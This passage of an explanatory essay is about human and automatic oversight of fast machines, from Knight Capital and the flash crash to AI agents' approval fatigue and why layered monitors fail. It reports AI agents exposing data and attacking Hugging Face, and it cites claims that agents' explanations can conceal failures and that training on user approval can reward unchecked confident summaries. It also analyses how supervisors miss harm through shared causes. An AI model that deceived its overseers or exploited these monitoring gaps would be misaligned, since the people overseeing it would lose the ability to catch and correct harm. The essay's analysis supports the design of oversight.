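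That is nearly 1,500 trades a second, far too many for anyone to approve or even read. But the staff only needed to find the faulty server or cut off the system's access to the market, and 45 minutes was ample time to cut it off. They spent much of that time trying to work out what was wrong. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then started using the old function too. If the staff had reacted faster, they might only have made this mistake sooner.

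The first sign of trouble came at about 8.01, when Knight's systems began sending staff emails that mentioned an error involving the old function. They sent 97 in all. The company hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The emails were not very informative, and a reader might have needed some time to see why they mattered. But staff had about 89 minutes to ask a colleague before the market opened at 9.30 and the bad trades began.

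Speed made the confusion much more expensive. Knight lost more than $10 million a minute while its staff looked for the cause. If the system had traded a thousandth as fast, and the losses had fallen in proportion, the same 45 minutes of confusion would have cost about $460,000, which the company could have afforded.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks in many steps, for instance by searching files and writing and running software. Many ask their users for permission before taking certain actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to these agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer".

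Mitchell and colleagues argue that people have to supervise agents while they work, because checking the finished result doesn't reveal every error and developers can't test every possible sequence of actions beforehand. But users are also trying to get a job done, and for each request for approval they may need to understand the agent's plan, remember what it has already done and foresee what its next action might damage. Agents produce plans and actions faster than people can review them. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call *approval fatigue*.

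An agent's explanations may not help, since they can misrepresent the reasons for its actions or conceal a failure. A user who relies on them is in a similar position to the Patriot crew, who had little information that didn't come from the machine. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and others in which experienced programmers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that software was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

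Over longer periods, users may also lose the skills they need to spot mistakes, or never acquire them if they learn a job with an agent's help. The evidence here is weaker. One study found less connectivity between brain regions when people wrote essays with the help of a language model, but Mitchell and colleagues describe this as initial evidence, and the study didn't measure whether those people would miss an agent's errors. Other evidence comes from users who report finding it hard to stay engaged. Lost skill also needs a different remedy from fatigue, because rest may restore a tired user's attention but won't teach a programmer to find faults she has never had to find herself.

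Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This difference makes supervising an agent harder, though people could still get better at it with experience. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will have enough time to do so, because agents are changing so quickly.

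Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor supervision could make itself worse. Developers may treat users' approval as evidence that an agent did well and train it accordingly. If tired users approve confident summaries without checking them, the training can reward such summaries, which may make the next user even less likely to check. The paper presents this loop as a possible result of how developers train and evaluate agents, but doesn't measure it.

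A high approval rate doesn't show that users have stopped paying attention. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 actions an agent asks to take would do harm. A user who rejects only those 20 still approves 98 per cent of the actions, close to the 100 per cent of a user who approves everything. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether users spend less time on each review while approving just as often, and whether they take longer over more complex actions. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether users catch them. If a user catches five of 20 planted errors, about three-quarters of similar real errors are probably getting through.

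Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often just to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. That loss of trust may matter less for AI agents if their users already trust them too much. Planted errors still add to the user's work, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to judge staff for other purposes.

Some other proposals try to save the user's attention for important decisions. An agent can complete a batch of related changes and show them together, or a program can carry out routine checks before the user sees anything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex tasks. It recommends human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, with fewer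 approvals for agents that have proved reliable. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but people pay least attention to machines that have proved reliable, so they may take less care over the approvals that remain.

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) consider this requirement ill-suited to agents designed to work largely without people.

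### When nobody is looking

In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026). That delay is short compared with some later ones.

From 11 to 13 July, agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In June, agents had accessed a portal for Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for older people, but this became known only in August.

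Human reaction time matters little in delays this long. A supervisor who takes two seconds to press a stop button adds only two seconds to a nine-day delay. OpenAI may have spent part of its delay tracing an attack that someone had already noticed, since Hugging Face disclosed it four days before OpenAI identified its agents. But while the attack was under way, nobody both knew whose agents they were and could stop them.

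Slow reactions don't fully explain the Patriot or Knight cases either. The Patriot crew came closest to running out of time, but they needed time mainly to identify what they were looking at. Slowing down the Patriot's computer wouldn't have given them more time, because the supposed missile would have approached just as fast. Knight's staff failed to read the warnings and then misunderstood the fault. Clear examples may be scarce partly because engineers usually automate jobs in which a second's delay decides the outcome, as they do with airbags and emergency reactor shutdowns.

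The faster a machine runs, the more damage it can do while people work out what is wrong, as happened at Knight. Speed can also be why nobody is looking, because a fast machine produces more records than people can read. Its owner may store only some of them and read fewer still. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that uses agents to check new customers. Recording every step would be impractically expensive, and the records would be spread among several companies that don't share them.

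Automatic alerts reduce reading, but someone still has to deal with the alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many false, and regularly miss important ones. They report that 71 per cent of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. In the bank, a reviewer also has to know enough about lending and the law to tell whether an agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against a customer, which is harder than sorting alerts by urgency.

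Srikumar and Nguyen also report that the share of agents' tools that take direct action, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27 to 65 per cent between November 2024 and February 2026. They recommend focusing on the agents that could do the most harm, so that an agent that checks loan applications gets more attention than one that summarises meetings.

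## Can people keep control by setting limits in advance?

A bank that can't read everything its agents do can still control them with rules set in advance. It can, for instance, block them from the payments system or hold every unusual decision until morning. Such rules can restrain a fast machine as well as a slow one, provided the system enforcing them is fast enough and the people who wrote them foresaw the problem.

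### Interlocks, shutdowns, halts and delays

An interlock makes an action impossible unless some condition holds. A microwave oven can't run with its door open, and railway interlocking stops a signaller from sending two trains onto the same stretch of track. Because the interlock prevents the dangerous situation from starting, nobody has to notice it and intervene in time.

Reactor designers assume that some dangerous situations will arise. A reactor's protection system compares measurements such as power and coolant pressure with limits that engineers chose beforehand. In many reactors, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. If a measurement crosses its limit, the system cuts the current, and the rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. Operators can diagnose the fault afterwards. The rods also fall if the magnets lose power for another reason,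 so that kind of failure interrupts electricity generation but doesn't leave the reactor running unprotected.

Exchanges halt trading when prices move too far or too fast, and usually restart it after a set time. They can also slow trading permanently. The American exchange IEX delays each incoming order by 350 microseconds to protect slower trading programs from the fastest ones. A person can't do anything in that time, so a delay meant for people has to be long enough for them to understand what is happening, like the bank's ten-minute hold on payments.

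### The crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash of May 2010 tested several rules set in advance in a single afternoon. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it. According to their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), worries about European government debt had already unsettled the markets when a mutual fund company began a large sale at 2.32 p.m.

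The company wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program set to sell at a target of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same number, which the company made partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price, had taken more than five hours.

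High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell very quickly, were probably among the first buyers. They avoid holding many contracts for long, so they soon began selling, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, and the program's target for the next minute is to sell 900. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 30,000 a minute, the target rises to 2,700, even though the number of people who want to buy contracts and keep them hasn't grown.

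The price of the E-Mini fell by about 3 per cent between 2.41 and 2.45 p.m. Then, in 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The buy orders waiting in the market shrank to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds.

At 28 seconds past 2.45, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, said the price had just fallen 12.75 points, or more than 1 per cent, in about half a second. The exchange had installed the software to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each of these sales can push the price down to the level that sets off the next. According to IFM (2011), a financial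 education body, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange carried out no trades.

Trading resumed after five seconds. The price steadied and soon began to rise. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, calculated that the E-Mini fell 5.1 per cent in the 13 minutes before the pause and rose 6.4 per cent in the next 23.

### What the pause proves

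The market recovered even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2.51. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold roughly 40,000 afterwards, while prices were rising. Buyers had returned. The CFTC and SEC suggest that buyers may have been unable or unwilling to act while prices were moving so fast, in which case a short pause could have been enough to bring them back.

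However, nobody can rerun the afternoon without the pause, and a price that has fallen far enough tends to attract buyers anyway. Five seconds is also much too short for people to find the cause of a crash, so the pause can't have worked that way. A committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well. But according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee also warned that five seconds might not be enough after major news.

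The E-Mini's pause didn't protect individual shares. Many firms that traded shares had programs that stopped when prices moved beyond preset limits, so that people could assess the situation. Those people didn't know whether their price data were wrong, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, or whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but they could cover only some of their shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Many others withdrew from the market.

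Each firm protected itself by pausing, but together the pauses left some shares with almost no buyers. These shares kept falling after the E-Mini had begun to recover. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled all these trades after the market closed, but most kinds of damage cannot be reversed in this way.

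The exchange's pause stopped both buying and selling, while the firms' pauses removed buyers and let selling continue. Kirilenko and colleagues favour short pauses that apply to everyone, followed by a coordinated reopening. They found that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it.

### Price swings faster than people

The flash crash and recovery took about 36 minutes. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, counted 18,520 much shorter crashes and spikes in share prices between 2006 and 2011, more than a dozen per trading day. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), gives the criteria: the price had to move in the same direction at least ten times in a row and change by more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds. One of the crashes took 25 milliseconds.

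A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that she is in checkmate, and people in many situations need at least a second to notice a signal and react. The 1.5-second limit guaranteed that people would have little or no time to respond to these events, so that isn't a finding. But shorter events were also more common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000. The statistical pattern of the events' sizes also changed once those shorter than a second were included. Johnson and colleagues interpreted this as a shift from a market of people and machines to one in which only machines could respond.

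They attributed the shift to crowding. A very fast program has to be simple, so it can consider only a little of the recent past. In their model, programs that look at the last three price movements have 16 strategies to choose from. With 100 programs, about six share each strategy on average, and programs with the same strategy buy or sell together. Programs that look at the last nine movements have 1,024 strategies, so they rarely share one.

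If programs were reacting to one another in this way, the price should move in many small steps. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) checked this in 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60 per cent of them, a single order moved the price by at least 0.5 per cent, and a person could have placed that order. The data recorded times only to the nearest second, which made it harder to see what happened within an event.

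*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) blamed market rules. Several exchanges trade the same share, and the rules protected only the best price on each, so large orders could sweep through the worse prices behind it. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) used more precisely timed data on 100 heavily traded shares. It found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on a single day. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, a sign that few orders were available. The paper concluded that this shortage mattered more than whether people or programs were trading, but it lacked the complete order records needed to confirm this.

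The critics have the better evidence about the cause, but that doesn't make intervening easier. If one person's clumsy order sends a price down in 25 milliseconds, nobody can stop the fall halfway. An exchange can only limit the damage beforehand, for instance by refusing trades too far from the last price. Regulators introduced limits on short-term price movements after the 2010 crash, as Braun and colleagues mention. Not every event needs stopping, since about a quarter of those they studied had almost reversed after one more trade.

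### A simple controller in reserve

Stopping a machine also stops its useful work. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an alternative, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can prove safe with a simpler, lower-performing one that engineers can verify. A switching device monitors the system and normally leaves the complex controller in charge. If the system nears a state from which the simple controller could not recover it, the device switches to the simple controller. Sha's examples included the Boeing 777, which backs up its sophisticated flight controller with one based on the older 747.

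Suppose a learning program is driving a train at 40 metres a second towards the end of the line, and the simple controller only brakes. Full braking slows the train by one metre a second every second, so the train needs 800 metres to stop. But the switching device takes a second to check the train's position and apply the brakes, and the program might spend that second accelerating at the same rate. The train would then travel 40.5 metres, reach 41 metres a second and need another 840.5 metres to stop. The device therefore has to start the handover at least 881 metres from the end of the line. The train will then stop in time even if the program is trying to crash it, and nobody has to understand how the program works.

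The engineers do have to understand the train. They need accurate measurements of its speed and position, and they must know the weakest braking it will ever have and the worst the program can do between checks. If wet rails reduce the braking by a fifth and the engineers haven't allowed for this, the train will reach the end of the line at about 18 metres a second.

The simple controller also needs a safe state to put the system in. A stopped train is usually safe, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup controller has to keep flying it. A reactor still needs cooling after its control rods have dropped, because its fuel continues to produce heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then disabled their cooling and three cores melted.

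Simplex therefore suits machines whose dangers engineers can measure and calculate. It is much harder to apply to an AI agent that sends emails and edits files, because nobody knows how to calculate an equivalent of braking distance for such an agent.

### Rules that miss their purpose

In the story of the monkey's paw, the father has two wishes left after his first one kills his son. He tries to correct his mistake by wishing for his son to come back, but this wish goes wrong in the same way as the first, and a ghost knocks at the door. He uses the last wish to send it away.

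Wiener expected machines to follow instructions as literally as the monkey's paw grants wishes in W. W. Jacobs's story. He thought learning machines might one day decide when to launch missiles, and would have to practise on war games because there could never be enough real wars to learn from. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while destroying the country.

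The fund's program likewise followed its rule and helped crash the market. Another rule in force that day required market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell, to quote prices at all times so that investors could always find someone to trade with. Firms that had withdrawn from trading could still comply through automatic quotes as low as a penny or as high as $100,000, and some investors ended up trading at a penny a share.

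A machine that follows instructions literally is more dangerous when it is given a goal than when it is given a limit. If the goal is badly chosen, the machine may do more damage the better it works. A device that only halts trading can halt it unnecessarily or fail to halt it, but it can't start selling. A limit can still fail to serve its purpose. The bank's limit of £10,000 a day would let a thief take £9,999 every day, or more than £3.6 million a year.

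### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a more general problem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety is, roughly, that a regulator needs as many responses as there are disturbances to counter.

Suppose that whenever a regulator responds to two different disturbances in the same way, the outcomes differ. Each response can then produce a given outcome for only one disturbance, so a regulator with four responses can bring at most four disturbances to the same outcome. If there are 12 disturbances, there will be at least three different outcomes (12 divided by 4). If only one outcome is acceptable, at least eight disturbances will lead to unacceptable outcomes, however well the regulator chooses its responses.

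This limit doesn't apply to some devices, because one response works for many disturbances. Dropping a reactor's control rods, for example, stops the chain reaction for dozens of faults. An owner who will accept a stopped machine whenever something goes wrong may need only one response, but keeping the machine working takes more, because a response that corrects one fault may make another worse.

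Each extra response makes the enforcing device more complicated. A device that could respond suitably to everything a capable AI agent might do could be almost as complicated as the agent, and engineers could no longer verify it as they do Sha's simple controller. Reducing what the machine can do is often easier. An agent that can only read files needs fewer rules than one that can also delete them.

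### The cost of slowing down alone

An owner who limits a machine may lose business to a rival who doesn't. Speed is very valuable in trading, and Johnson and colleagues report that one company was laying a new transatlantic cable to save five milliseconds. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders were much more likely than market makers to take the last 100 contracts at a price just before it changed, leaving slower traders to pay more or sell for less. A firm that added a one-second safety check to every order could hardly compete for those contracts.

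People make the same argument about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human approval. A crew that has to approve each shot may lose to an enemy whose weapons fire immediately, so a country may feel it can't wait for approval. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre warned that this could lead to a "flash war", in which opposing automated systems react to one another and escalate a conflict before people can stop it. Nobody can halt both sides of a war at once the way an exchange can halt all its traders.

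Armed forces also have reasons not to automate everything. Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and a weapon that may start an unwanted war is of little use to a commander. But these reasons may matter less in a crisis, when each side fears that the other will fire first.

The pressure is much weaker if everyone has to slow down together. The five-second pause of 2010 applied to every E-Mini trader, so no firm lost business to a faster rival by obeying it. Countries could agree to similar limits on weapons, but they would find it hard to check that others were complying. Whether a weapon waits for human approval before firing might depend on a software setting, which an inspector can't see from outside.

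### Lem's safety brake

People can also keep the power to overrule a machine if its rules turn out badly, though Stanisław Lem thought they would struggle to use it. In "The Dangers of Electrocracy", part of *Summa Technologiae* (1964), he imagined a "black box" that manages a country's economy. It makes the machines that run individual companies obey rules such as labour law. It learns from its mistakes, and nobody knows how it reaches its decisions. It has to announce every change it intends to make, and human advisers can stop it with a "safety brake".

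In Lem's first example, the machine predicts that population growth will lower living standards. It plans to reduce women's fertility by adding a chemical to the drinking water. The advisers understand what this would do and stop the plan.

In a later example, one medicine prevents tooth decay and another prevents baldness. Each causes a genetic mutation that is harmless alone, but the two together reduce fertility. Without any information about genes, the machine finds that births fall as more people take the tooth medicine. It reports this to the advisers and starts promoting the medicine. The advisers test the tooth medicine on animals, which haven't been given the baldness medicine, and find no effect on fertility.

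The advisers have the authority to stop the machine and plenty of time to do it, because the mutations take years to spread. But they can't tell that this plan is harmful. If they stop every plan they are unsure about, Lem wrote, the machine's regulation becomes "rather illusory" and society may fall into chaos. If they stop only plans they know to be harmful, they will let this one through. Even if they do stop it, the machine may look for another way to lower the birth rate, such as encouraging people to marry later.

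An automatic brake acts without delay, but someone has to decide beforehand what will trigger it. If the exchange had set its pause to begin after a very small fall in price, the pause would have interrupted trading constantly. If it had required a very large fall, the pause might have come too late. The software can also fail by misreading prices or by not stopping the market when the rule requires it.

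Software that checks a market and can stop it is itself an automatic supervisor, as are the reactor's protection system, the switching device on the train and Lem's black box, which supervises the companies' machines. People who set limits in advance don't have to keep up with the fast machine, but they must rely on a second machine that acts too quickly for them to correct it.

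## How do automatic supervisors fail, and does another layer help?

An automatic supervisor can pass something bad, which is a *miss*, or stop something good, which is a *false alarm*. Its designers can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. Suppose a program checks 100,000 payments a day for a bank, and ten of them are fraudulent. If it misses 10 per cent of frauds and wrongly stops 1 per cent of honest payments, it catches nine frauds a day and stops about 1,000 honest payments. If the designers adjusted it to stop only 100 honest payments a day, it might catch only six frauds.

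Because fraud is so rare, more than 99 per cent of the payments that the first version stops are legitimate. A clerk who reviews them will soon expect every alarm to be false, and the nine real frauds look much like the legitimate payments.

### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker near Moscow indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly told them it was a false alarm. The Soviet warning satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

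In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He thought an American surprise attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radar had also found nothing, so unlike the Patriot crew in 2003, he had information that didn't come from the machine he was checking. A missile from the United States would also have taken about half an hour to arrive, which left him a few minutes to think.

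Petrov later estimated that he had about an even chance of being right. If the attack had been real, his decision would have left his superiors less warning time. Because nuclear attacks are so unlikely, an officer who dismissed every alarm would almost always be right, but he would also dismiss a real one. The number of missiles gave Petrov better evidence of a false alarm, because he would have expected a real attack to look different.

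Petrov at least knew that his system had raised an alarm. An automatic supervisor can also stop working without any sign, which engineers call a *silent failure*. When there is no fire, a broken smoke alarm is as quiet as a working one, so the people in the house can't tell that it's broken.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio left 50 million people without electricity in eight American states and Canada. The Register (2004) reported that investigators had listed the silent failure of an alarm at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, among the blackout's direct causes.

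The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes how FirstEnergy's alarm program failed. The program alerted operators to important changes in the readings that the company's computers collected from power lines and other equipment. It gave its last valid alarm at 2.14 p.m., then got stuck on one alarm while new readings piled up and overflowed the memory set aside for them. Engineers can set up such a system to warn operators if the alarm program itself fails, but nobody had done so at FirstEnergy.

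The rest of the system went on collecting accurate readings for a while. The operators could have found the trouble by checking their many screens one by one, but they had no reason to, because they took the lack of alarms to mean all was well.

At 2.41 the server running the alarm program failed, and its software moved automatically to a backup server. The alarm program was still frozen after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the first server at 3.08. Its diagnostics correctly showed that every expected program was running, but the alarm program was still frozen. The staff didn't ask the operators whether the alarms had come back. They first heard about the alarm problem from an operator at 3.42, almost an hour and a half after the last valid alarm.

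By then FirstEnergy had lost three major lines. The first touched an overgrown tree at 3.05 and disconnected, although it was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. The other lines then carried more current, which heated them and made them sag further, and two more had hit trees by 3.41.

At 2.32 a neighbouring power company, AEP, telephoned about a line that had just disconnected and reconnected. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. The dead alarm was probably worse than no alarm, because the operator treated its silence as evidence against a true report.

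A regional coordinator called MISO also supervised FirstEnergy. MISO's software for estimating the state of the network began giving bad results at about 12.15. An analyst fixed the problem but forgot to set the software to run automatically again, and went to lunch. Somebody noticed at about 2.40, but the software failed again because it had the wrong information about a line in southern Ohio. It was fully working again at 4.04, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

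FirstEnergy's backup failed because it inherited the stuck program. MISO's software failed for unrelated reasons, so the overlap was a coincidence, but not an extraordinary one, since MISO considered its software still under development. If two supervisors are each independently out of order one hour in ten, both will be out of order at once for about 88 hours a year.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the industry's reliability council, blames the blackout on the people and organisations who had let problems develop, and objects to naming the failed alarm or the trees as causes. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before, for example, and the company had not cut back the trees. This is fair, but it weakens the case for more layers, because a company that neglects its alarm may neglect a second one too.

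### How long an idle monitor stays broken

A monitor that responds only to rare problems can be broken for months before anyone finds out, whereas people soon notice a fault in a machine they use every day.

Suppose an alarm fails on average once in ten years, and an engineer tests it once a year and immediately repairs any fault. It has about a 10 per cent chance of failing in any one year. The failure can come at any time between tests, so on average the alarm then stays dead for six months. Over many years, it is dead for about 5 per cent of the time:

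*fraction of time dead ≈ failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2 = 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.05*

Monthly tests would reduce this to about 0.4 per cent. If nobody ever tested the alarm, it would have a 63 per cent chance of being dead after ten years.

These figures assume that the test finds every fault. FirstEnergy's restart diagnostics checked that the alarm program was running, but not that it could raise an alarm. If a yearly test can find only half of the possible faults, the other half build up undetected, and after ten years there is a 39 per cent chance that one of them has disabled the alarm. A better test simulates a fault on a power line and checks that the alarm sounds in the control room.

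Engineers can also make a monitor send a regular signal for as long as it works, and treat a missing signal as an alarm. The signal has to depend on the part that checks the readings. Otherwise, the program could keep sending "all is well" every ten seconds while that part is stuck.

A second alarm helps, but by less than one might expect. If each alarm is dead 5 per cent of the time and the engineer tests both on the same day, both are dead about 0.33 per cent of the time, even if they fail independently. This is higher than the 0.25 per cent obtained by multiplying, because both are almost certainly working just after the test and both are most likely to be dead just before the next one. Testing them six months apart reduces the figure to about 0.21 per cent.

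### Two healthy computers that shut down together

The European rocket Ariane 5 had two identical units for measuring its position and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the main computer could switch over if the active unit failed. On the first flight, in June 1996, both units shut down within a fraction of a second of each other, and the rocket broke up about 39 seconds after the launch sequence began.

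The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to software written for the earlier Ariane 4. The software converted a measurement related to the rocket's sideways speed into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained sideways speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the measurement became too large to convert. The engineers had identified seven measurements that might cause this error but had protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They had concluded that the other three could not become too large.

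The software responded to the error as its specification required, by reporting a fault and shutting down its processor. The backup unit shut down first. The active unit did the same in the next 72-millisecond cycle, leaving the main computer with no working unit to switch to. The main computer treated diagnostic data in the active unit's last message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket veered off course.

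The check that shut down the units was an automatic supervisor, and it raised a false alarm. The failed calculation served no purpose after lift-off, and the equipment was otherwise working. The board pointed out that the units could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's position.

The designers had thought mainly about random hardware faults, and a backup unit makes sense for those. If each unit breaks down on one flight in 1,000, and the breakdowns are independent, both will fail on about one flight in a million. But two copies of the same program respond to the same measurement in the same way, so a backup doesn't protect against a mistake in the program. Engineers could have found this mistake by simulating the new rocket's flight path on the ground, but nobody tested the units that way.

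### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a supervisor misses 10 per cent of harmful actions. If three such supervisors check every action, any one of them can stop it, and they make their mistakes independently, a harmful action gets past all three with probability

*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.*

If a tenth of each supervisor's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a wrong entry in a shared database, then 1 per cent of harmful actions get through for that reason alone. Each supervisor also misses about 9 per cent for reasons of its own, but all three miss the same action in this way only about 0.07 per cent of the time. In total, about 1.07 per cent of harmful actions get through, more than ten times as many as before.

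| Number of supervisors | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if a tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.007% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.001% |

A second supervisor helps a lot whether or not the supervisors share a cause of failure. If they do share one, a fourth and fifth add almost nothing. Reducing the mistakes each supervisor makes independently also helps little, but correcting half the errors in the shared database would nearly halve the total failures.

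More supervisors also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly stops 1 per cent of harmless actions, three independent supervisors will together stop about 3 per cent when any one of them can stop an action. The owner could instead require two of the three to agree before stopping an action, which would reduce false alarms to about 0.03 per cent but let through 2.8 per cent of harmful actions. The same three supervisors can therefore be much better than one at catching harm or at avoiding false alarms, depending on how the owner combines their decisions.

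### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Long before Ariane 5, software engineers proposed *N-version programming* as a way to avoid shared mistakes. Several people or teams write separate programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system takes the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. The method assumes that people who work separately will make different mistakes.

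Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each program only after it had passed 200 tests.

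They then ran every program on a million randomly generated cases and compared the answers with those of another program that had already passed several million tests. Six of the students' programs made no mistakes, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

But two or more programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. Based on their individual failure rates, independent programs would have failed together in about 126 of the million tests, but these programs did so in 1,255. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, and the gap was far larger than that level required.

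Some shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge of mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the programs got some borderline cases wrong. At least two programmers overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from different universities also failed together, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

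Knight and Leveson had studied one fairly small problem, with programmers who mostly had little professional experience, and they claimed only that a system with several versions may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence suggests. They didn't claim that extra versions were useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* by accusing them of misdescribing it.

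### Why hard cases defeat separate designs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programmers who never communicate can write programs that fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, and if many programmers would get a particular input wrong, two chosen at random are quite likely to both get it wrong.

Their model gives each input *x* a difficulty *θ(x)*, which is the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. The chance that one randomly chosen program fails on *x* is *θ(x)*, and the chance that two separately chosen programs both fail on it is *θ(x)²*. Averaging over all inputs gives

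*chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.*

If the failures were independent, the formula would have only the first term. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is positive unless every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. The same formula applies to the two alarms tested on the same day, with the time since the test replacing the input's difficulty.

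The effect can be large. Suppose 90 per cent of harmful actions are easy to recognise, and a typical supervisor misses 5 per cent of those. The other 10 per cent are hard to recognise, and it misses 55 per cent of them. Overall it misses 10 per cent, like the supervisors in the table. If three such supervisors check every action, all three will miss about 1.7 per cent of the harmful ones, even if their designers had no contact with each other. That is 17 times the figure for independent supervisors. Nearly all the harmful actions that get through are ones that are hard to recognise.

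Eckhardt and Lee worked out a similar example for majority voting, using invented but plausible figures for difficulty. A vote among five programs made failures about 100 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, failures would have been more than 100,000 times rarer. It took 17 programs to match the reliability that five independent ones would have had.

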